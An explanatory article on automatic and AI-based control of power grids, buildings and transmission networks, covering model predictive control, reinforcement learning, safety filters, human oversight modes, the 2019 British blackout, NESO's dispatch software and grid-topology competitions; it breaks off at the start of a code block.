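# AI control of power grids, traffic and buildings without human operators

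## How automatic control works and what prediction adds

Power grids, road and transit networks and large buildings run partly on automatic control, in which devices and programs read measurements and send commands to equipment without a person in between. A thermostat switches a boiler, a traffic signal changes when a sensor in the road detects a car, and a protective relay disconnects a damaged power line in a fraction of a second. But control-room staff decide which power stations run, traffic engineers choose signal timings, and building managers set heating schedules. Software that forecasts weather, demand or traffic and chooses actions based on the forecast could take over part of this work, and in some places already has.

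How much AI can take over from human operators depends partly on the control method. Methods differ in what designers must know beforehand and in what they can guarantee about how the system will behave. Both matter more when nobody is there to correct a mistake. The strength of the evidence also varies. A good result in a simulator is weaker evidence than one in a field trial, which is weaker than years of daily operation.

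### Feedback, and why it comes late

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and sends commands. The household thermostat is a simple, familiar example. It measures the room temperature, compares it with a setpoint (the target value, say 21 °C) and turns the furnace on if the room is colder. In the example from Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the room warms to slightly above the setpoint, the furnace stops, the room cools to slightly below it, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this feedback because the effect of each command comes back to the controller as a new measurement.

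Feedback works even when little is known about the system it controls. The same chapter compares two cruise controls for a car. One fixes the throttle at the position that gives 65 mph on a level road, without using the speedometer, so a 1% uphill gradient slows the car by 5 mph. The other adjusts the throttle in proportion to the gap between the desired and measured speeds, so the same hill slows the car by about 0.05 mph. A stronger correction shrinks the error further, but one that is too strong can make the loop unstable, as when someone turns up a public-address amplifier until it squeals.

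Most industrial loops use a refinement, the PID controller, which sums corrections for the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted controller in industry, because it is cheap, simple and robust.

All of these controllers respond mainly to an error that already exists, and in a building the response is slow. Heat has to pass through pipes, floors and air before it reaches the sensor, which itself lags behind the air around it. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a simulated 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The permitted temperature band was narrow while the family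 was at home and wide otherwise. Over two-week test periods, a conventional feedback controller missed the band by an average of 59.1 kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour). Of these, 29.3 fell in the two hours after the band changed. The changes were scheduled, but the controller had no input for the schedule and so never heated in advance.

The textbook compares plain feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car. Its remedy is to feed known information forward. For example, demand for electricity follows a daily cycle, so a power station's boiler can produce more steam shortly before demand rises in the morning instead of after.

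### Planning with a model

Model predictive control (MPC) turns this kind of anticipation into a routine:

1. Forecast the outside influences, such as weather and demand, for the next hours.
2. State an objective, a number to make as small as possible, such as energy cost.
3. State the constraints, the limits that the plan must respect.
4. Compute the sequence of commands that gives the best value of the objective within those limits.
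5. Carry out only the first command.
6. Measure again, discard the rest of the plan and make a new one.

In mathematical form, the controller solves this problem at every step:

```
choose        u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁
to minimise   ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

subject to    x₀ = s
              xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)      for k = 0, …, n−1
              h(xₖ, uₖ) ≥ 0             for k = 0, …, n−1
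              g(xₙ) ≥ 0
```

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of both methods, gives this general form without the term d. The letter k counts time steps, and n is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The state xₖ contains the information needed for the prediction at step k, such as the temperature of a room and its walls, or the charge in a battery. The first state, x₀, equals s, the state that the controller has just measured or estimated. The commands are uₖ, and dₖ represents the forecast influences that no command can change. The model f computes the next state from the present state, the command and the forecast. The function ℓ gives the cost of one step. V assigns a cost to the state at the end of the horizon, so that the plan does not save money by finishing with a cold house or an empty battery.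 The functions h and g express the limits during the plan and at its end, respectively.

In the Brussels simulation, the state consisted of five temperatures, including those of the room, walls and floor. Every 15 minutes, the planner took about four seconds to compute 96 steps covering the next day, then set the heat pump for the next 15 minutes. With the version that enforced the comfort band most strictly, deviations from the band totalled 4.3 kelvin-hours, compared with 59.1 for the feedback controller, and energy use was 8% lower. These conditions favoured the planner, because the forecasts were exact and Liebeskind and colleagues had fitted its model to the same simulator that it then controlled, so savings in real buildings need to be measured in the field.

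### A battery over three hours

Suppose a building has solar panels, an empty 2 kWh battery and a grid connection limited to 3 kW. The battery can deliver 2 kW and loses no energy. Under a simple rule, the building exports any solar surplus and imports any shortfall. A planner with a correct three-hour forecast can do better by storing the surplus.

| Hour | Demand | Solar | Simple rule: grid | Planner: battery at end of hour | Planner: grid |
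|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 kW | 5 kW | exports 2 kW | 2 kWh | 0 |
| 2 | 3 kW | 3 kW | 0 | 2 kWh | 0 |
| 3 | 5 kW | 1 kW | needs 4 kW, limit is 3 kW | 0 | imports 2 kW |

Under the rule, 1 kW of demand goes unserved in hour three. The planner meets all demand in that hour with 2 kW from the grid, 1 kW below the import limit. In the notation above, x is the battery's charge, u is the power going into it, d is the demand and solar forecast, and f adds each hour's charging to the existing charge. The cost ℓ is imported energy, and h keeps the battery between 0 and 2 kWh and the import at or below 3 kW. The horizon matters just as much, because a two-hour plan ends before the shortage and so gives no reason to store energy.

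Now suppose solar output in hour one is 4 kW instead of the forecast 5. Only 1 kWh goes into the battery. In hour three the building is again short 4 kW, the battery covers 1, and the grid has to supply 3, which is exactly the limit. A forecast error of 1 kW in a single hour has used up the whole margin. A real battery also loses a little energy when charging and discharging, which would push the import over the limit.

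Planning again can repair this. At the start of hour two, the controller measures 1 kWh in the battery instead of the planned 2. The grid connection is idle in that hour, so a new plan can buy 1 kWh and bring the import in hour three back down to 2 kW. But an objective that counts only imported energy does not favor this plan, since the total is 3 kWh either way. The designer has to write the reserve into the problem, for instance by planning with an import limit of 2 kW although the cable carries 3. Reiter and colleagues describe more general versions of this idea. Robust MPC plans for every disturbance within stated bounds, and stochastic MPC uses probabilities.

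### When a limit cannot hold

A hard limit can leave the planner with no solution. If the house is already too cold at the start, no sequence of commands puts every later quarter-hour inside the band. Designers therefore often make such limits soft, so that the plan can violate them but incurs a penalty. The penalty is the size of the violation times a weight, and it is added to the cost.

The choice of weight has large effects. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested hard and soft comfort limits on simulated commercial buildings. The soft limit produces the same behaviour as the hard one once the weight exceeds the shadow price, which here is the extra energy and carbon cost of tightening the comfort requirement by one unit. With a lower weight, the optimiser saves energy by letting rooms drift out of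 the comfort band. The shadow price varied with building and climate. A weight that scored marginally better than the hard limit on the 30 training scenarios scored 3.9% worse on 48 other buildings. Somebody has to choose the weight before the controller runs, and in doing so decides how much discomfort a given saving is worth.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computation before the controller goes into service. A program, usually a neural network, tries out actions, mostly in a simulator. After each action it receives a reward, a number that might, for example, fall as energy use and discomfort rise. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of future rewards, generally with later rewards counting for less. The result is a policy that maps measurements directly to a command, without producing a plan that anyone could read. In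 the Brussels study, each learner trained on 1.2 million quarter-hour steps, about 34 years of simulated operation. It then needed 22 microseconds per command, compared with four seconds for the planner.

Reiter and colleagues note that many successful applications of RL use a model for training, though popular accounts often present RL as control without one. Unlike an MPC, the trained policy can then run without the model. The training simulator can therefore be as complicated as the designer likes, whereas the usual MPC model has to be simple and smooth enough for an optimiser to handle many times a day. However, if the equipment or the objective changes, an engineer can edit the model or the limits in an MPC, while an RL policy may need to be trained again.

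MPC and RL also differ in what they can guarantee. MPC can guarantee that limits hold, but only as far as its model and the assumed bounds on disturbances are accurate. For RL, Reiter and colleagues list probabilistic guarantees at most, and hardly any predictable behaviour in conditions that the training did not cover. In simulations by Liebeskind and colleagues, two learners trained with the explicit requirement of zero violations still missed the comfort band by 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours, compared with 4.3 for the strict planner. In the simulated experiments of Chen and colleagues, a learner with a fixed penalty in its reward never learned to meet the comfort requirement.

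Planners and learners differ less in energy use alone. With the same fairly heavy comfort penalty, the planner and learners in the Brussels house used within 2% of the same energy, although the learners violated the comfort band about twice as much. The learners also had less information, including no forecast of the heat from people and appliances. In the survey by Reiter and colleagues, MPC did better in most comparisons where a good model existed, by under 4% to 16%. RL did better in some comparisons with poor models, but those did not include robust MPC, which allows for a poor model.

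### Safety layers and fallbacks

Commands from either method need to be checked before they reach equipment. A safety layer, which is separate from theced planner or network and simpler than either, blocks or overrides commands outside fixed limits. Engineers can test it without understanding the planner or network that issues the commands. The simplest kind clips a command to the nearest limit, so if the highest permitted setpoint is 24 °C, a command for 26 °C becomes 24 °C.

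Clipping fails when commands that break no limit now lead to a state where failure can't be avoided. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In the battery example, exporting the surplus in hour one and leaving the battery empty in hour two break no limit, but at the start of hour three no permitted command can serve all 5 kW. A better layer therefore also checks where each command leads. One rule, set out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), accepts a command only if a prepared backup controller could still prevent failure from the resulting state. Otherwise the backup acts at once. The rule judges each command as if the backup were about to take over, a weakness that the review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) also points out, so it can reject a command that the main controller would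 have followed up safely.

The backup is one form of fallback, the simpler mode or the person that takes over when the main controller fails or its output is uncertain. Many buildings already have a backup. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe predictive software that only suggests setpoints, which the building's existing control loops carry out. If the software stops, those loops can keep holding an ordinary setpoint.

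A safety layer can itself fail. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it needs up-to-date estimates of the system's state, a corrective action that is available, and a fallback in case its own calculation fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted inputs. In a building, one faulty thermometer could mislead both the planner and the safety layer, even if they run as separate software.

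### Four modes of human involvement

If the fallback is a person, it matters what they are doing when the problem arises. Four arrangements are common enough to name.

| Mode | Who acts | With the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The software recommends and a person acts | A screen shows "charge now" and the building manager starts the charging |
| Approval | The software acts only after a person agrees | The command is ready and goes out when the manager confirms it |
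| Supervised | The software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene in time | The battery charges on its own and the manager has several minutes to stop it |
| Unattended | The software acts and nobody could intervene in time | The battery charges at night with nobody at the screen |

Whether a system runs in supervised or unattended mode depends on how quickly it acts. A person at a screen can supervise a heating plan that unfolds over hours, but not a device that finishes acting before the screen refreshes.

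One system can use different modes for different decisions, and power grids already do. *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a page from the US national laboratory NLR, notes that many parts of the grid respond to disturbances without immediate human intervention, by diverting power or triggering protection devices. Protective relays, and batteries that respond within a second to a change in grid frequency (how fast the alternating current cycles), work in unattended mode even when operators are in the control room. NLR's new software agents help to prepare planning studies, but human experts review the assumptions, validate the results and approve the decisions.

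## Balancing the British grid second by second

When a large power station fails in Great Britain, automatic equipment handles the first seconds. After that, engineers in a control room choose which power stations and batteries should raise or lower their output, though software increasingly picks the units for them. The engineers work for the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which was called ESO and belonged to the company National Grid until 2024.

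### Why the frequency falls

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so generators have to produce as much power as customers are using at every moment. When a power station disconnects, the remaining gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations make up the shortfall with energy from their heavy rotors, which spin in step with the alternating current. The rotors slow down as they give up energy, and the frequency of the current, normally 50 Hz, falls with them. If it falls too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

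The energy in a rotor grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. This gives the initial rate of fall:

```
rate of fall = ΔP · f₀ / (2E)
```

When the grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency initially falls at a rate of ΔP × f₀ / (2E), where ΔP is the lost power, f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in all the rotating machines. If Britain loses 1 GW while E is 200 GW·s, the frequency falls by 1 × 50 / (2 × 200) = 0.125 Hz per second. Automatic disconnection of customers begins at 48.8 Hz, which is 1.2 Hz below normal. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches that level in 9.6 seconds. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries usually connect through power electronics and add little to E. If E were only 100 GW·s, the same loss would bring the frequency down to 48.8 Hz in 4.8 seconds.

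A very similar event happened on 1 July 2019, when a cable importing 1,000 MW from Belgium tripped. According to ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), the rotating machines held about 201 GW·s that morning, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. Automatic response explains the difference between this outcome and the 9.6-second calculation.

### From inertia to the control room

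The stored energy in the rotors, or inertia, acts first. It needs no controller, but it can only slow the fall.

Generators and batteries with response contracts can stop a change in frequency automatically. They measure the frequency at their own site and change their output without waiting for an instruction. Some adjust continuously, while others switch when the frequency reaches a set value. Large numbers of household batteries and electric cars can do the same. People decide only how much response to hold, and they decide this in advance. Under the British security standard, a normal loss of a single source must not move the frequency by more than 0.5 Hz. A rarer, larger loss may take it outside the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz for no more than 60 seconds.

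If the response is too small and the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays in the local distribution networks cut customers off without anyone's approval. They disconnect about 5% of demand first, then further blocks of 7.5% and 10% if the frequency keeps falling. The distribution companies may reconnect customers only when the control room tells them to.

Dispatch is slower than the automatic response. Engineers instruct power stations and batteries to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz and free up the automatic response for the next failure. NESO's Quick Reserve service, introduced in December 2024, provides power within a minute of the instruction. Its Slow Reserve service, launched in April 2026, helps the grid recover after a major loss.

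### The power cut of 9 August 2019

All of these layers acted on a Friday afternoon in 2019. The times and figures below come from ESO's report.

| Time | Event | Generation lost so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Lightning hits a 400 kV line north of London. The Hornsea offshore wind farm drops by 737 MW and about 150 MW of small generators disconnect | 887 MW | 50 Hz |
| 16:52:34 | A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station trips (244 MW), then about 350 MW more of small generators | 1,481 MW | falling |
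| 16:52:58 | Automatic response stops the fall | 1,481 MW | 49.1 Hz |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips (210 MW) | 1,691 MW | falling again, after a rise to 49.2 Hz |
| 16:53:49 | Relays cut off 931 MW of demand | 1,691 MW | 48.8 Hz |
| 16:53:58 | Staff shut down the second gas turbine (187 MW) | 1,878 MW | recovering |
| 16:57:15 | Response and control-room instructions restore normal frequency | 1,878 MW | 50 Hz |

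The lightning strike was routine. Relays cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. But ESO was holding 1,022 MW of fast response to cover a largest expected loss of 1,000 MW, and the grid lost nearly 1,500 MW within about a second. With 210 GW·s of inertia on the system, the formula gives a frequency fall of 0.18 Hz per second, reaching 48.8 Hz within seven seconds. The fast response prevented that, although some providers delivered less than their contracts required, but none was left when the gas turbine tripped. At 49 Hz, protection at other sites then disconnected both generators and customers, which ESO had not expected and modelled as a net loss of another 200 MW.

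The 350 MW of small generators disconnected because their relays trip when frequency changes quickly, which can be a sign that their part of the network has become isolated. Some of these relays trip at 0.125 Hz per second. According to the formula, losing Hornsea and the steam turbine together would have made frequency fall by about 0.117 Hz per second. Losing the first 150 MW of small generators as well raises the rate to 0.135, above that threshold. These figures are averages for the whole country, and local rates differ, but the calculation suggests how one automatic protection can set off another.

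The relays cut off 1,152,878 customers, all of whom had power again by 17:37. Meanwhile, engineers called up another 1,240 MW to restore the frequency. UKERC's academic comment *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* notes that disconnecting customers could be said to have saved the system from complete collapse.

The large losses began with faults in automatic controls. At Hornsea, a poorly damped electrical resonance made the turbine controllers react wrongly to the voltage disturbance, and the turbines shut down automatically. Its operator, Ørsted, later changed the software. At Little Barford, three speed signals did not match. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) found no failure by ESO that contributed to the outage. The two generating companies each agreed to make a voluntary payment of £4.5 million. People also made a mistake during the recovery,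 when two distribution companies reconnected customers before ESO instructed them to. Ofgem said this could have jeopardised the recovery.

The longest disruption was on the railway, even though the overhead lines north of King's Cross stayed live. Software on two classes of Siemens commuter train disconnected the motors within 0.2 seconds of the frequency dropping below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart trains with the older version of the software by resetting the batteries, but trains with the newer version needed a technician with a laptop.

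The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains why Siemens used the stricter lock. A driver who did not know which fault had stopped the train might reset it and send power back into damaged equipment, risking fire or electrocution. That makes sense for a fault on one train. But Siemens also made low supply frequency a trigger, and that affects every train at once and passes without a repair. There were too few technicians for all the stranded trains.

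The Office of Rail and Road lists 29 locked trains, 22 of which needed a technician, but gives the total as 30 in its conclusion. ESO reports about 60 locked trains, about 30 of which needed a technician. Operators cancelled 371 trains, and full service took up to a day to return. Siemens accepted that a temporary dip should not have caused a permanent lock, and the regulator's actions included a software patch to remove the permanent lock.

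### What the optimiser picks and what engineers confirm

Electricity companies trade most of their power in advance. NESO corrects the remaining imbalance through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which power stations and batteries offer prices for raising or lowering their output. An engineer can fill a 500 MW gap with one or two large gas stations, or with dozens of small batteries. With the old software, each battery needed its own instruction, so using the large stations took far less work.

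The Open Balancing Platform, in operation since December 2023, takes over much of that work. Its bulk dispatch optimiser computes the cheapest set of batteries and small units to meet a given requirement and prepares all the instructions together. NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025) calls this semi-automated and gives an example in which seven clicks replaced 600. This is approval mode, since an engineer still sends the instructions. A faster version, added in March 2024, finds a solution in under ten seconds. That is still too slow to replace automatic response, because in the worked example the frequency had reached 48.8 Hz by then.

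Engineers make more of the decisions themselves where a power line is close to its limit. Since October 2025 they have been able to select many units from a list ordered by price, and the platform then creates and sends the instructions. The next step is an optimiser for these congested areas. The engineer sets the limit and selects the units that affect it, and the software returns the cheapest combination, ready to send with one click. NESO planned this for April 2026, but by March it had moved the date to between April and June.

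Nationally, the software only makes recommendations. The National Dispatch Optimiser computes a new solution for energy and one type of frequency response every five minutes, within the limits of the transmission network. NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) shows that in March 2026 it was still running in parallel with the system it is meant to replace. Engineers receive its results as targets for separate zones, so that the workload at each desk stays manageable.

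The usual measure of the effect on dispatch is the skip rate, the share of cases in which the control room used a more expensive unit although a cheaper one could have delivered the same energy. For batteries it fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). For pumped storage it fell from 59% to 49%. Not every skip is a mistake, because engineers also have to consider network limits and whether a unit is really available. The platform probably contributed to the fall, but NESO also changed how batteries report their availability in November 2025, and the figures don't show how much of the fall came from each.

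Holness-Mckenzie (2024) reported in *How are individual batteries performing in the Open Balancing Platform?* that weekly battery volumes were 47% higher in the eight weeks after ESO relaunched bulk dispatch in January 2024 than in the eight weeks before. But only about half of the volume went through the new platform. The estimate that bulk dispatch brings £66 million a year in benefits comes from NESO itself.

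Around the same time, Bukhsh told Utility Week about the optimiser, saying "We have taken out that human element." This is true of the choice between similar batteries, but an engineer still sets the requirement and people still decide whether to use the optimiser. Bukhsh also promised to publish the optimiser so that outsiders could check its results, which is hard to do with an engineer's judgement. That judgement is now under scrutiny too, as NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) announced in July an independent investigation into whistleblower allegations about operational decisions and record-keeping.

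To make use of a cheap battery, the software needs accurate data on how long it can last. Until now, battery operators have declared the power their units could sustain for 30 minutes, which leaves out much of what the units can do over shorter or longer periods. New rules require operators to declare the energy their units can deliver. NESO tested this with data from 19 units and found that the declared amounts overstated what was available because they included energy already promised to other services. An optimiser would have treated those figures as correct, so NESO changed the method before going further.

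NESO has larger ambitions for AI. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* presents "AI-powered dispatch of renewables" as the future of the control room. However, NESO's plans for September 2027 include sharing tasks among desks according to workload, which implies that engineers will still staff them.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Some gas power stations need hours to start, so NESO uses wind and solar forecasts well before dispatch to estimate how much demand will be left after wind and solar have supplied their share. Rooftop panels and small solar farms feed the local networks, so their output shows up in the control room mostly as lower demand. If the afternoon is cloudier than forecast, demand on the national grid appears to rise.

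The forecast also affects how much reserve NESO keeps ready. NESO used to apply fixed reserve settings, but by March 2026 it was using machine-learning models in live operation to set the amount from demand, wind and system conditions. It expects the models to help it avoid buying reserve it does not need. A model that underestimates uncertainty would save money on most days but leave too little reserve on a bad day, so average savings alone are a poor test of the models.

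Demand forecasts have been getting worse in absolute terms. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on an energy blog, puts the average day-ahead error at 800 MW in the first half of 2026, up from about 600 MW in earlier years. The likely reasons are growth in small-scale solar, batteries and car charging, which make demand on the national grid harder to predict. The largest error relative to demand was 27%, on 13 June 2026.

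Forecast errors cost money. If wind output is 800 MW below forecast for an hour and replacement power costs £50 per MWh more at short notice, the extra cost is £40,000. If output is too high, NESO may have to pay generators to produce less. Reserve adds a cost even when the forecast is right. NESO's *June 2026 Monthly Balancing Cost Report* (2026) gives a total of £302 million for the month, but this also includes paying generators to change their output because of congestion, so forecast errors explain only part of it.

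### Automatic generation control and a proposed replacement

In North America and continental Europe, computers do some of the work that British engineers do through dispatch. Each control area runs automatic generation control, a feedback loop that every few seconds calculates an area control error (ACE) and adjusts the setpoints of selected generators to bring it towards zero. In its usual form:

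```
ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) + β · (f − f₀)
```

Exports are the net power flowing to neighbouring areas, and β, in MW per Hz, is how strongly the area responds automatically to a change in frequency. The formula shows which area has to act. Suppose a power station fails and the frequency is 0.05 Hz low. If β is 1,000 MW per Hz, the frequency term is −50 MW. If the failure is in another area, local generators have already responded and exports are 50 MW above schedule. The ACE is 50 − 50 = 0, so the area does nothing more. If the failure is local and exports are 450 MW below schedule, the ACE is −450 − 50 = −500 MW, and the area has to add 500 MW. Great Britain is a single area with only direct-current cables to its neighbours, and it has no such central loop.

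In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) proposes replacing the conventional calculation with a decision transformer, a neural network of the kind used in language models but trained to predict the next control action instead of the next word. Every tenth of a second, it receives the last 3.2 seconds of measurements and actions and a target for future reward, then outputs changes to the setpoints of 48 generators. It learned from 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller, with random noise added to vary the examples. In use, the target is set higher than the rewards in those examples, in the hope that the network will combine their best parts.

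Two checks screen the network's commands before they reach the generators. The first uses a linear approximation to estimate how each change would alter the flow on 233 lines, and also checks voltages and the size of the change. The second check treats the whole grid as a single machine and simulates one second ahead, using the same physics as the formula for falling frequency plus a damping term. It rejects the command if the frequency of the 60 Hz grid would fall to 59.4 Hz or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If either check rejects a command, the conventional controller takes over for that step. The whole cycle takes about ten milliseconds.

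In a simulated model of the north-eastern American grid, the new controller reduced accumulated ACE by more than 99%, but the conventional controller had already kept it close to zero, at 0.26 MW·s, and the simulator forced generation and demand to balance at every step. The lowest frequency was therefore the same with both controllers, and the new one cost about 2% more to run. It was also worse at damping oscillations between New York and New England. A separate analysis of small disturbances found no more damping than with no controller, though Shamseldein argues that this kind of analysis cannot capture what the network does. The second check would not detect such an oscillation, because a single machine has no other machine to swing against.

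The safety checks rejected fewer than 1% of commands in the main test, but 99.9% when the grid had its original, higher inertia. In another test, a separately trained copy of the transformer model had 95 to 100% of its commands replaced. The fallback worked in these cases, but the conventional controller was then running the grid and the transformer model contributed almost nothing.

The tests also left out much of what makes a grid hard to run. All the data was synthetic, with no delayed or corrupted measurements. Neither check covers voltage collapse, in which voltages fall out of control across an area. The first check lets a generator change its output by 300 MW in a tenth of a second, far faster than a real power station can. In the test of 20 line failures, the power-flow calculation found a solution for only one, so it is unknown how the controller would cope with losing most of the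 important lines.

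## Software that reroutes power in a simulated transmission grid

A transmission line can overload even when generation across the grid exactly matches demand. Power from a wind farm divides among all the paths to customers, with more of it flowing along paths with lower impedance, and operators cannot send it down one chosen line. A line is congested when its flow approaches or exceeds what it can safely carry. If protective equipment then disconnects the line, its power moves to neighbouring lines and may overload those too.

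Operators therefore plan by the N-1 criterion, which requires that the rest of the grid be able to carry the power after any single element fails. Two identical parallel lines that each carry 60% of their limit break this rule, because if one fails, the other has to carry 120% of its limit.

Operators usually relieve a bottleneck by redispatch, which means paying a generator on one side to produce less and another on the far side to produce more. Managing congestion in Germany cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Changing how the lines connect to each other can replace some redispatch. It costs little because it uses circuit breakers that the grid already has, and these can often withstand tens of thousands of operations (Han, Xu and Hill, *Power Grid Topology Control*, 2026).

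### Splitting a substation in two

Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to busbars, which are heavy conductors. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. When the coupler is closed, the busbars act as a single point in the grid. Opening it splits them into two points, and the operator can choose which lines and generators connect to each.

Suppose two groups of wind turbines, producing 140 MW and 100 MW, feed one substation. Two lines, each with a limit of 150 MW, run from there to a city, and the first opposes the current half as much as the second. With the coupler closed, the first line carries 160 MW and the second 80 MW, so the first is overloaded. The operator opens the coupler, leaving the larger group of turbines on the first line and the smaller group on the second. The lines then carry 140 MW and 100 MW, both within the limit, and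 the turbines produce as much as before, but each group now depends on a single line.

Finding a good layout is difficult in a large grid because there are so many possibilities. Each element at a substation can go on either busbar, so a substation with ten elements has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments, half of which are mirror images of the other half. The total for a grid is the product of the numbers for its substations. For a test grid with 186 lines, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives a theoretical upper bound of 2⁵³² layouts, a number with 161 digits.

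Strict limits on the layouts reduce the number of possible plans but still leave a very large number. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, studied part of the Dutch high-voltage grid and allowed at most three open couplers at a time. That still left at least 19,590 layouts for each hour, or more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans for 24 hours. Each layout must also be checked against the failure of any single component.

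One solution is to shortlist grid layouts in advance. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) selects a few for typical combinations of wind and demand. On a 118-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point), the shortlist lowered generation costs over a simulated year. Another is to train a program to recognise good switching actions, which a series of competitions has tested.

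### Learning to Run a Power Network

The French transmission operator RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which took place every year from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submit a program that runs a grid in a simulator called Grid2Op. The 2026 edition is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project that also covers railways and air traffic. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes that edition's rules.

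Each scenario covers one week in five-minute steps. At every step, the program receives the state of the grid, the planned outages and a forecast for the next hour. It can reassign elements to busbars, switch lines, change the output of generators, curtail wind and solar power, and use storage. In each of three regions, it may rearrange one substation and switch one line per step, and must then leave that equipment unchanged for three steps.

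A line trips if it stays above its limit for more than three consecutive steps, so the program has about 15 minutes to relieve an ordinary overload. A line trips immediately if it exceeds twice its limit. A scenario ends early if the simulator can no longer find a valid power flow or if the generators cannot deliver what the program requires.

An opponent program also disconnects lines without warning. It chooses from a list of 22 lines and attacks each region on a separate schedule, with an average of 30 hours between attacks and two hours per attack. Within a region, the most heavily loaded line on the list is four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded one.

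The cost of running the grid determines 80% of the score, and the share of available renewable energy that the program uses determines the other 20%. Both parts range from −100 to 100. On the cost part, doing nothing scores 0 and an immediate blackout scores −100. A program can keep the grid running in more scenarios than another program and still score lower if its operating costs are higher.

### A game-playing method on 14 substations

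AlphaZero mastered board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. An entry built on this idea won the 2022 competition. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) used a small grid with 14 substations and 20 lines to study what makes the approach work.

The program takes no action until a line reaches 98% of its limit. It then simulates up to 250 continuations. In each one, it tries a switching action, follows the grid to the next critical moment and tries another action there. It runs more simulations on the branches that turn out well. The scenarios ran for up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

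| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, a basic RL method | 89 | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, another RL method, changing generator output | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching inside substations | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO with further refinements ("Rainbow") | 7,403 | 91.80% |
| AlphaZero method, original reward | 7,486 | 92.83% |
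| AlphaZero method, reward for survival only | 7,937 | 98.43% |

The best result is 6.6 percentage points above the best other learned controller, but 5.6 of those points came from changing the reward. A reward based only on whether the grid was still running worked better than rewards that also scored costs or spare capacity. The program also learned fastest when its input was only the line loadings, without voltages or other measurements. Search without a learned policy or value estimate still kept the grid running for an average of 7,220 steps, so much of the performance came from looking ahead in the simulator.

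The percentages slightly overstate the method's performance because they average the highest performance each of four training runs reached. The method also needed far more training than the refined PPO controller, about 40 million steps compared with about 100,000.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network on a 14-bus grid and then fitted a decision tree to its choices. The tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions with 100 possible endpoints, completed 59 of 100 three-week scenarios. The network completed 37, and doing nothing completed 3. In about 90% of the cases used to build it, the tree chose the same action, rearranging one particular substation. The small size of the grid matters here. After mirror images are removed, it offers only 203 actions, counting doing nothing, and a handful of them may be enough.

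An engineer can read such a tree and object to it, which is an advantage over a neural network. However, the tree's success suggests that the small grid has a few standard problems with standard solutions. The tree can also complete a scenario without operating the grid safely. In one scenario it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which the simulator tolerates for a few steps.

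### Simulating each action on 118 buses

The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 competition ran a grid with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. It works much like model predictive control, but it compares single actions, each followed by no further action, instead of complete plans. It contains no neural network.

When all lines are below 90% of their limits, the controller restores curtailed wind and solar power and moves generators back to their cheapest output. Under moderate stress it adjusts generators and storage in advance. It starts the full search when a line is forecast to reach 130% of its limit without intervention.

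The controller starts its search by collecting possible actions. It has a library of 907 rearrangements at 40 substations, compiled beforehand from simulations of stressed grids, and selects those near the congested lines. It also lists as many as three lines that it could switch off to push power elsewhere, and several changes to generators, storage and renewable output.

A separate optimisation works out the best combination of such changes for the present layout. In simplified form:

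```
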